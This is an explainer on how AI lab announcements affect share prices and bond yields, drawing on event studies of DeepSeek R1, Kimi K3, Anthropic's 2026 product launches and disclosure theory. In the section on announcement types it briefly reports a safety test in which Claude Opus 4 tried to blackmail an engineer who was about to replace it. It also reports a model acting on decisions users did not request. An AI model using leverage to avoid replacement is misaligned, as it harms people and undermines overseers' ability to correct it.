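# Market-moving AI capability announcements and what labs choose to disclose

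## What is a capability announcement, and who gains or loses money from one?

A capability announcement is any public statement by an AI lab that changes beliefs about what AI can do, what it costs or how safe it is. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; most of the others are in the United States or China. These announcements used to matter mainly to researchers and software developers. Investors now follow them too, because anyone can buy shares in several of the labs or their owners, and because companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres based on guesses about what the next models will do.

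Much of the news concerns frontier models, which perform at or near the best level available when they are released. Some are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, as Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*. Closed models stay on their developers' servers, and customers pay to use them there.

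### The kinds of announcement

The most visible kind of capability announcement is a model release. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. Releases usually come with test results. Moonshot published scores that were strongest in coding, the use of software tools and long chains of action, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model third overall on its own composite index. A lab can also publish a score, or a mathematical proof that a model found, without letting outsiders use the model.

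Claims about cost and price are a separate kind of capability announcement. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, released its R1 model in January 2025 and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), when OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that training the underlying base model cost $5.576 million. Outside estimates for other frontier models of the period ranged from $79 million to $192 million, though DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and trial runs. Taboga notes that most of the evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency came from DeepSeek itself and that later analyses raised doubts about it.

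Research papers often come out months after a release and clarify what the launch left vague. A peer-reviewed paper on R1 later reported that reinforcement learning, a late stage of the model's training, cost about $294,000 in computing. That figure is easy to mistake for the cost of the whole model, but it is about a nineteenth of the reported cost of the base model alone.

A system card is the document a lab publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a staged scenario in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Moonshot made a milder admission about Kimi K3, saying that the model can be too eager when a request is ambiguous and make decisions the user did not ask for.

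Labs also announce what they will hold back. The standard early example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 while releasing only a smaller version, saying that people might misuse the full model. It released the full model that November. Today many labs routinely hide or summarise the intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers, which makes the model harder for competitors to copy and has little effect on ordinary users.

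The last type is the incident report, in which a lab describes something that went wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese labs, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities and train their own models on its answers. The accusation remains contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3. An incident report like this can change beliefs about several companies at once. If K3 did learn from Claude, its scores are weaker evidence of what Moonshot can do unaided, and also evidence that rivals can copy Anthropic's work more cheaply than its investors might hope.

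### Who owns the labs

Whether an announcement shows up in a price, and in whose, depends on ownership.

| Lab | Ownership in December 2026 | Where outsiders can see a price |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public company since 19 November 2026 | Its own shares, on Nasdaq |
| OpenAI | Private; filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 | Funding rounds; futures on cryptocurrency exchanges |
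| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet shares |
| Meta's AI lab | Division of Meta | Meta shares |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 | SpaceX shares |
| Zhipu AI | Public company | Its own shares, in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | Public company | Its own shares, in Hong Kong |
| Moonshot AI | Private; reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing | Reported valuations |
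| DeepSeek | Private; affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund | No traded price |

Anthropic is the most recent to go public, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The people who hold most of the shares do not control the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that registered the offering with the US market regulator, a company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the board.

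OpenAI is also preparing to go public but is at an earlier stage. It filed confidentially in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and its finance chief told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Until then, the closest thing to a daily price for OpenAI is a futures contract on cryptocurrency exchanges, though Taboga warns that thin trading may limit what such contracts reveal. Moonshot's plans are less firm, but reports in the days after the Kimi K3 release said it was pursuing a listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

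A lab's announcements move the share price much less when the lab is part of a larger company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* names SpaceX as xAI's owner, and SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and buyers of those shares were investing in all of these businesses. Alphabet and Meta similarly have advertising income, and the Chinese conglomerates Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi have large AI labs alongside their other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax don't have comparable other businesses to dampen the effect.

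Big technology companies also have money at stake, because they own pieces of labs they do not control. Lichtenberg (2026), citing Anthropic's final prospectus, reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. At the offer price those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would lift its share to 23.6% if it could convert them all, which a 12% cap currently prevents. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in OpenAI, and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in November.

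These stakes affect their owners' published profits. When a private lab raises money at a higher valuation, its existing investors mark up what they hold and book the difference as a gain. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from an upward revaluation after a funding round. These paper gains can reverse, but they mean that a lab's announcements can affect the reported profits of companies that had no part in making them.

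### How a lab profits

A company receives no money when investors trade its shares on an exchange, so a higher share price helps a lab indirectly, when it sells new shares, pays its staff in shares or uses them to buy another business. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion shares in its November offering, according to Anthropic (2026), so each extra dollar on the price would have raised about another $1.1 billion. A lab's announcements are less closely linked to the share price when the lab is part of a conglomerate. In August 2026 Meta's shares rose almost 2% before the market opened, after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an essay that Meta would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models. The shares were still down about 10% for the year. The essay, described in International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026), also promised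 several other models and urged Washington to lift restrictions on American developers, so the release is only one possible cause of the small rise.

Private labs feel the effect at the next funding round, when a higher valuation lets them raise the same money by selling a smaller share of the company. Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) that OpenAI first sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and in November 2026 closed the first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. Raising the full $30 billion would mean selling about 2% of the company at the higher valuation and 2.4% at the lower. Reuters linked the lower valuation to a general cooling of sentiment towards AI companies, not to anything OpenAI had announced. Good test results can help a lab negotiate a round, but investors' mood may matter more.

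Staff hold shares too, and the price matters most to them on the days when they may sell. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The researchers who test a lab's models and write up the results are among its employees, so they have a financial interest in how the public receives their findings. This doesn't show that any of them has acted on that interest, and people who expect to hold most of their shares for years have some reason to care about the company's reputation for honesty.

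The most obvious benefit to a lab is new customers. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. But customers consider more than a model's scores. Taboga cites a study covering May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many competing models. Open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at around an eighth of the price, but closed models still handled some 80% of the traffic. Users were paying for reliability, integration with their other software and not having to switch. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US labs had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, though their absolute volume had grown nearly fortyfold since January 2025.

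A good announcement also helps a lab recruit. Researchers who could work anywhere tend to prefer labs with the strongest models, and an offer of shares looks better when the shares seem likely to rise. This benefit is hard to measure, but it gives labs a reason to publish research that customers won't read.

### Whose prices move outside the lab

The first group that can gain or lose is suppliers, especially the companies that design and make AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron. A more capable model can raise the demand that investors expect for chips, while a claim that a lab trained a good model cheaply can lower it. Many traders read DeepSeek R1 as such a claim when Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. In November 2026, all five companies also bought shares in Anthropic, alongside Google and Microsoft, in a private sale of about $26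 billion, so they now stand to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value as well as from its spending.

The cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have the most mixed interests. Google sells Anthropic computing power, resells Claude to its own cloud customers for a fee, owns a large part of the company and competes with it through Gemini. Anthropic's prospectus describes its cloud partners as firms that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A strong Claude release therefore raises the value of Google's stake and its fees but hurts Gemini, and an outsider cannot easily tell which effect is larger. Google's income from selling Anthropic computing power changes less in the short run, because Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, however much it uses. Microsoft has a similar interest in OpenAI.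 Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

Good news from one lab usually hurts its rivals, and the closest rivals lose most. After Kimi K3 came out, Taboga recorded the largest share-price falls at Zhipu and MiniMax, which also sold open-weight models and had little else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent publish such models but earn their money elsewhere, and their shares barely moved. Both of his comparisons overlap with other large events, including an earnings season and, in 2026, a re-escalation of war between the United States and Iran, so he treats the pattern as suggestive and does not claim a cause.

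Announcements can also affect companies that build no models. If a model can do work that a software firm or an outsourcing company now sells, investors may lower their forecasts of that firm's sales. If the same model makes a bank's or a hospital's paperwork cheaper, they may value the bank or the hospital operator more highly. A software company can gain by using AI to write its code, but could lose sales if its customers do the same. Price claims matter especially to companies that build on other companies' models. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

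### Why only surprises count

A share price already reflects what investors expect, so an event moves it only to the extent that the outcome differs from those expectations. If traders see an 80% chance of a successful release that would add $10 to a share, the price already includes about $8 of that gain. Success then adds about $2, and failure removes about $8.

An impressive model can therefore leave its maker's shares flat, or push them down if investors had hoped for something better. The surprise can also come after the release. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Taboga's reading of the market commentary, prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once adoption figures and outside analyses had begun to circulate and investors had evidence beyond DeepSeek's own claims.

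## How far do announcements move prices?

A share can fall on the day of an AI release for unrelated reasons, such as a rise in interest rates, an escalating war, or poor company results. To isolate the effect of one piece of news, economists use event studies, which measure how far a price moved around the news beyond what the market's movement explains. Some widely quoted figures on AI announcements come from event studies. Others are plain price changes over a day or two, which are much weaker evidence.

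### How an event study works

The researcher picks the date when the news reached investors and an event window, the days around that date over which to measure the price change. A short window includes less unrelated news, but a longer one also catches slow reactions and trading before the public announcement.

The researcher also needs to know how the share normally behaves. For this they take an earlier stretch of trading, typically 100 days or more and ending some weeks before the event, and fit a straight line relating the share's daily return (its percentage change in price) to the market's. The slope of the line, β (beta), is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. The intercept, α (alpha), is what the share tends to earn on a day when the market stands still. The abnormal return, AR, is the share's return minus the return that this usual relation predicts:

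AR = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window.

Suppose a share has a beta of 1.5 and a negligible alpha. On the day of a rival's release, the market falls 2% and the share falls 9%. The expected fall is 1.5 × 2% = 3%, so the abnormal return is −9% − (−3%) = −6%.

Whether a 6% fall is large depends on how much the share price usually moves in a day. If its daily abnormal returns average zero, with a standard deviation of 2%, a 6% fall is three standard deviations. Under a bell curve, a move at least that large, up or down, would happen by chance on about one day in 370. Real share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so such moves are somewhat more common than that. Large chance moves are also more likely over a longer window, because the standard deviation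 grows with the square root of the number of days. Over three days it would be about 3.5%, and a cumulative abnormal return of at least 6% in either direction would happen by chance about one time in twelve.

Researchers reduce this noise by averaging over many companies and many events. This works only if the observations are independent, and eight companies in one industry on one date are close to a single observation. The method also cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive in the same window.

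### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga's comparison of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 uses plain price changes. He took the closing price at the start of each window and the closing price at the end, and did not adjust for the market. The R1 window starts on Friday 24 January 2025 and ends on Monday 27 January, so it covers a single day's trading. The K3 window, from 15 to 17 July 2026, covers two. These are some of the changes that Taboga recorded:

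| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq-100 (large companies on Nasdaq, many in technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | no price | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |

The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga attributes this to investors learning different things from the two releases. DeepSeek's claim of very low costs was news about the demand for chips, so it hit chip companies hardest.

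Moonshot made no such claim about K3. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on the tests in Artificial Analysis's index. Running the full index cost 29% less with K3 than with Sol, but 3.4 times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Investors therefore had little reason to think that frontier AI had become much cheaper to make. They had learned that the market had one more strong supplier, which was worst for the companies most like Moonshot. Until then, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index, and MiniMax had the only open model that could take in images and video directly.

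The K3 window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares, as well as the earnings season and the US–Iran war. Taboga points out that other news could have hidden part of a release's effect as easily as added to it, so the figures for both releases can't be treated even as upper limits.

If Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the S&P 500, a 1.5% fall in the index accounts for 3 points of Nvidia's fall. That leaves about 14 of the 17 points in January 2025, far more than ordinary variation, but only 1.6 of the 4.6 points in July 2026, which a volatile share could easily lose over two days for no special reason. This rough adjustment subtracts slightly too much, because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the S&P 500 and its own fall pulled the index down. Ordinary market movement would not account for Zhipu's 35% move, though news about the company itself could.

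The R1 event is also hard to date. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January, a holiday on which US markets were closed, and an event study with a two-day window starting on the 21st would have missed Nvidia's crash on the 27th. Taboga took his dates from market commentary, and the commentators already knew when prices had fallen. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day before the crash, so investors may have been reacting to the app's popularity as much as to anything DeepSeek had announced.

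Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, avoided part of this problem by measuring returns from the release. The window runs from 21 to 28 January, the day US search interest in DeepSeek peaked, and Zhao adjusted returns for market movements and for patterns linked to company size and to share price relative to book value. Companies that make generative AI or supply the hardware for it had a cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. Companies likely to use it, which Zhao identified by counting AI terms in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, gained 1.2% relative to companies that had not mentioned it. The gain came to about $200 billion across 733 companies, a third of the roughly $600 billion that Nvidia alone lost on 27 January.

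A gain of 1.2% over six trading days is small, and Donald Trump took office on the day of the release. Zhao therefore repeated the test, replacing the words about AI with words about tariffs and then the election, and found no effect. The gains also did not reverse over the following month, as they might have if excitement alone had caused them. The study is an early draft, but it supports Taboga's reading of January 2025 with a better method.

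An event study can measure how investors revised their expectations, but not whether the new expectations were right. Cheaper models did not reduce the demand for chips, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

### Anthropic's announcements in early 2026

Investors blamed Anthropic for several sharp falls in other companies' shares in February 2026. On Friday 30 January the company released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. One reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, were down nearly 18% at one point. Goodman reports losses of about 15% for Thomson Reuters, 14% for LexisNexis owner RELX, 13% for Wolters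 Kluwer and nearly 20% for the online legal service LegalZoom.

The Nasdaq-100 fell 1.6% in the same sell-off. A share with a beta of 1.5 would have fallen 2.4% with it, so the market's decline explains only a small part of these losses. A coincidence is less likely because the companies that fell hardest were the ones whose products the new plug-ins resembled, and they were listed in several countries.

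But earlier that week a Canadian bank had also cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, and the share had already lost nearly half its value in a year. Investors had been selling software shares for months, according to the technology news site DIGIT. A share that halves over a year loses about 0.3% on an average trading day, so the trend cannot explain a 15% fall in one day. But it suggests that investors were already nervous and that the plug-ins may have prompted sales that many of them were already considering.

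The press disagreed about which announcement was responsible. Reuters reported that "some investors" blamed Anthropic's plug-ins (*Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, 2026). A few days later, Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributed the wider software sell-off to worries about coding tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Share prices fell again on 20 February, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that searches software for weaknesses and proposes fixes for a person to check. It was available only as a limited preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, lost nearly 25% that day. The security company CrowdStrike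 fell nearly 8% that day and about 11% more on Monday 23 February, a combined loss of about 18%.

Analysts at Barclays thought the selloff made little sense and told clients that the tool did not compete with any of the companies they covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). The abilities were not entirely new either, since Google and OpenAI already had similar tools, as the newsletter article *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* noted. If only surprises move prices, the surprise may have been how serious Anthropic was about entering the business, or how other investors would react. The short-term price change alone is not enough to tell either of these from a real change in the companies' prospects.

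On the same Monday, news outlets covered a third Anthropic claim, that Claude can help modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks and insurers still depend on. Shares in IBM, which earns money from COBOL systems, had their steepest one-day fall since 2000, according to a Reuters report cited by Gong (2026) in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*.

Gong ran an event study on 31 companies. Eight were vendors that maintain or modernise old systems, such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant. Sixteen were banks, insurers and payment companies that use them. The other seven were software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Intuit, and their average return served as the market benchmark. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the vendors had a mean cumulative abnormal return of −6.39% and the financial companies −2.61%.

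The vendors' figure is large, and its standard error is only 1.4 points. But the evidence behind it is thinner than that makes it look:

- Gong examined three dates and chose 24 February for the main analysis partly because it showed "the strongest cross-sectional separation in the data". Picking the date with the clearest result makes a result of that size more likely to appear by chance. Around an Anthropic webinar on 27 January the vendors lost 2.2%, and around an Anthropic labour-market report on 5 March they lost almost nothing.
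- Most of the fall came before the chosen date. Counting only 24 and 25 February, the vendors lost 0.92% and the financial users gained 0.26%. So about 5.5 points of the vendors' loss fell on 23 February, the day of the news coverage, when cybersecurity shares were also dropping.
- The benchmark was not neutral. On 24 February Anthropic announced links between Claude and several software companies' products, and software shares jumped. Salesforce and Intuit were among the companies named, and both are in the benchmark. A rise in the benchmark makes every other company's return look worse.
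- The eight vendors are in the same line of business and fell on the same day, so they tell us much less than eight independent observations would.

Shares in the financial users fell around all three dates, although in theory a bank that can replace its old systems more cheaply should gain, as Gong had suggested it might. How often a company's filings mentioned old technology did not predict its fall. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory, which seems right. It is reasonable evidence that investors marked down IBM and similar companies on COBOL news, but weak evidence of how much such news moves prices in general.

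### What happens at a typical release

All of these episodes are well known because prices moved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also made many announcements that traders ignored, but newspapers rarely report on shares that stay flat. To measure how a typical release affects prices, researchers need a list of releases chosen without regard to how prices moved afterwards.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, list 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers, from 2024 to early 2026. To find which shares were sensitive to AI, they built a weekly measure of growth in AI use from data on tokens, spending and users at the model marketplace OpenRouter. For each US company, they estimated how strongly its share price had moved with that measure over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in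 the overall market.

The ranking reflects how companies' shares had recently moved with AI use, whatever the reason, so it is not a list of technology companies. The S&P 500 member with the highest average sensitivity was AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, and the lowest was the vaccine maker Moderna. The chip designer AMD was near the bottom.

Around the 29 frontier releases, shares in the most sensitive fifth of companies beat those in the least sensitive fifth by 1.7% between the release day and five trading days later. After adjustment for the market and five other common patterns in share returns, the gap shrank to 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level. Over shorter windows, the adjusted gap was about half a percent and not significant. Around the 36 other releases, the gap was 1.0% before adjustment and a statistically insignificant 0.25% after.

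These numbers are small beside the 15% and 25% falls of February 2026, partly because they are averages over hundreds of companies and partly because most releases are not much of a surprise. The gap also began to open several days before the release. Leaks and well-founded rumours could explain that, as could a tendency for labs to release models when AI shares are already doing well.

The sensitive companies also did better in weeks without frontier releases. They beat the least sensitive companies by 0.60% a week over the whole sample and by 0.34% with the release weeks left out, so over half of the advantage has no direct connection with release dates. A rising group of shares will show some gains around any dates an event study uses, so the adjusted figures deserve more weight than the raw ones.

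The timing of DeepSeek's R1 also affects the results of Borri and colleagues. Their calendar lists the model twice, on its release date of 20 January 2025 and on 27 January, when the US market recognised it. Their event study uses the release date, so the five-day window only just includes the 27 January crash and the shorter windows miss it.

### Government bonds

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect and on how much they value future money compared with money today. To isolate the second, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds (Treasuries), whose payments are fixed in advance and don't depend on any AI company's success.

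A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until the government repays. For a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in *h* years, the price P and the yield y are linked by

P = 1 / (1 + y)ʰ

so the yield falls when the price rises. On a ten-year bond yielding 4%, a fall of 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) raises the price by about 1%.

Theory suggests that yields should rise if investors come to expect dramatic change from AI. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, and so do people who think humanity may not survive. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer higher yields.

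Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI made a major release. In the July 2026 version of their study, they found that bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily. Rather than average the price changes, Andrews and Farboodi fitted an equation to every day's change in yield, written here in simplified form:

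Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + ε(t)

Here Δy(t) is the change in the yield on day t. The sum runs over every release whose window includes that day, j is the number of trading days from the release to day t, and α(j) is the average effect at that distance from a release. ε(t) is the change due to everything else. The sum of the α's across the window is the total change around a release. The method assumes that every release has the same pattern of effects and that the effects of neighbouring releases add together, which can be only roughly true.

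They also checked whether the releases signaled faster or slower AI progress. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will arrive, under a specific definition that includes robotic abilities. For 17 of the releases, the median forecast moved closer, and for the other 13 it moved further away. Yields fell substantially around the first group, while the changes around the second were too small to distinguish from chance.

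Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other things moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi ran three tests for chance. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as in the real list, and checked how often the random dates produced changes as large as the real ones. In the time-shift test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield history forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. In the rank test, they checked whether the releases that moved the Metaculus forecast most were also the ones that moved yields most. The results below are p-values, the probability that chance alone would produce something at least as extreme, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A common threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

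| Releases | Test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought the forecast closer | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed it further away | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| All 30 | Rank | 0.003 | 0.441 |

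The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window but weak for the longer one, which produced the headline figure of more than 10 basis points. The time-shift test requires many months of data after each release, so it excludes every release after early July 2025.

Several other checks supported the finding that yields fell around the 17 releases. Leaving out any one release made little difference, and yields still fell with two or three left out, though for some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant. This mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and threw the bond market into turmoil. At long maturities, the result also held when Andrews and Farboodi allowed for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew their random dates from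 Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences or government data releases.

It is hard to explain why yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi note that outsiders sometimes have early access. The testing organisation METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But it would take more than a handful of testers to move the Treasury market for two weeks. Public rumours could have lowered yields, or something else may have been pushing them down at those times.

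The meaning of the fall is also uncertain. In the simplest economic model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, has become less likely. Each release would have cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that comes to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when the same releases made forecasters expect advanced AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations:

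- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares. If the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose income, they will save more, even while the economy as a whole grows faster.
- Wealthy households save a large share of any gain. If AI makes them richer, their extra savings have to go somewhere, and some go into Treasuries.
- Faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The cost of insuring against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this.

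None of these explains why yields did not rise when a release disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were not really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose slightly on average even around those 13 dates. Andrews and Farboodi leave the cause open.

Shares hardly reacted. Under the same method, the S&P 500 and Nvidia both mostly followed the path that random dates would produce. The study's main list has no DeepSeek release, so it omits the AI event that moved Nvidia most. Still, this is some of the best evidence against the idea that every major model moves the stock market. Nvidia's crash in January 2025 was an exception, and a study built around it would give a misleading picture of other releases.

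### Open and closed models

Nearly all of the 30 releases were of closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the bond study to 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open-weight models from developers such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases, as in the original study, but rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Across all 47, the average change was roughly zero.

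One possible reason is that companies invest differently after an open release. Any firm can download and adapt the model, so many firms may borrow to build their own systems, which would push yields up. A closed model concentrates the investment in a few technology companies with plenty of cash. Björkegren offers this as one of many possible explanations. Investors might also expect the gains from open models to go to different people.

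The evidence is stronger for the fall around closed releases than for the rise around open ones. The rise has p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, and in one version of the permutation test most of it lay inside the range that random dates produce. The gap between the two groups, 27 to 30 basis points, was significant at the 1% level in the main analysis. But Björkegren also split the releases by the model's test scores, its distance from the frontier, country and the Metaculus forecast. Licensing gave the clearest difference, and the clearest of several splits will look somewhat stronger than it is.

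In his larger sample, it made no meaningful difference to yields whether a release brought the Metaculus forecast closer or pushed it further away, but Andrews and Farboodi's strongest findings depend on that division. They report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek to their list, so the disagreement may come from the other open releases he included, or from the months that only one of the studies covers. Either way, the claim that AI releases lower bond yields depends on which releases are counted. Both studies support the more cautious claim that yields fell around the main closed releases of 2022 to 2025.

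### The announcer's own price and everyone else's

Very little of this evidence is about the announcing lab's own shares. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no traded shares when they released R1 and K3, and Anthropic was still private in February 2026. The studies of many releases pooled announcements from different labs. So the largest recorded reactions are in the shares of rivals, suppliers and companies whose products the new model might replace.

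The futures contracts on private labs cover one case, the K3 window, in which contracts linked to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic fell 1.8%. These are again rivals' prices, in thinly traded markets, and Taboga doesn't treat them as comparable with shares. The nearest example of an announcer's own price is Meta's shares, which rose almost 2% after the company promised to open-source Muse Spark 1.2, but other news came with that promise.

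Anthropic's listing will eventually allow a better test. Its shares have traded for only about two weeks, and Gong's method uses about 100 trading days to estimate a company's usual sensitivity to the market, or beta. A researcher could use the beta of similar companies instead, although no listed company is very similar to Anthropic.

There are reasons to expect other companies' share prices to move more than the announcing company's, at least in percentage terms. A lab's investors usually expect a good release already, and at Alphabet or Meta it affects only one part of a huge business. A new legal or security tool can threaten most of what a small specialist sells, and the specialist's investors may not have expected it. Someone who knew about Anthropic's security tool a day early would have profited most by betting against JFrog.

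## What does economic theory say a company will publish, and when?

A company that gains from a higher share price has a reason to publish good news and withhold bad news. In 1981 two economists showed that under certain conditions withholding bad news doesn't work, because investors take silence as a bad sign. Much of the research since then has tried to explain why companies keep quiet anyway.

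### Why silence can look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a box of apples. A buyer can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Since the buyer assumes the worst that the seller's words allow, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

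The same reasoning works for a group of companies. Suppose each company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each company knows its own value but investors don't, so investors pay the average value of all the companies they can't tell apart.

1. If every company stays silent, investors value each one at 0.5. Any company worth more than 0.5 gains by revealing its value.
2. Once those companies have done so, the silent ones are worth between 0 and 0.5, and investors value each at 0.25.
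3. Companies worth between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by speaking up, and the value of silence drops to 0.125.
4. This continues until only a company worth 0 has nothing to gain.

In what economists call unravelling, the price of silent companies falls until only the least valuable have reason to stay silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, gives a short proof. A company stays silent only if it is worth no more than the price investors pay for silent companies. If those companies vary in value, their average value is below that price, so investors are paying too much and the price must fall. It stops falling only at the lowest possible value.

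Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has many separate facts about a product and can report or conceal each one. Both proofs need strong assumptions, which fit AI labs to different degrees:

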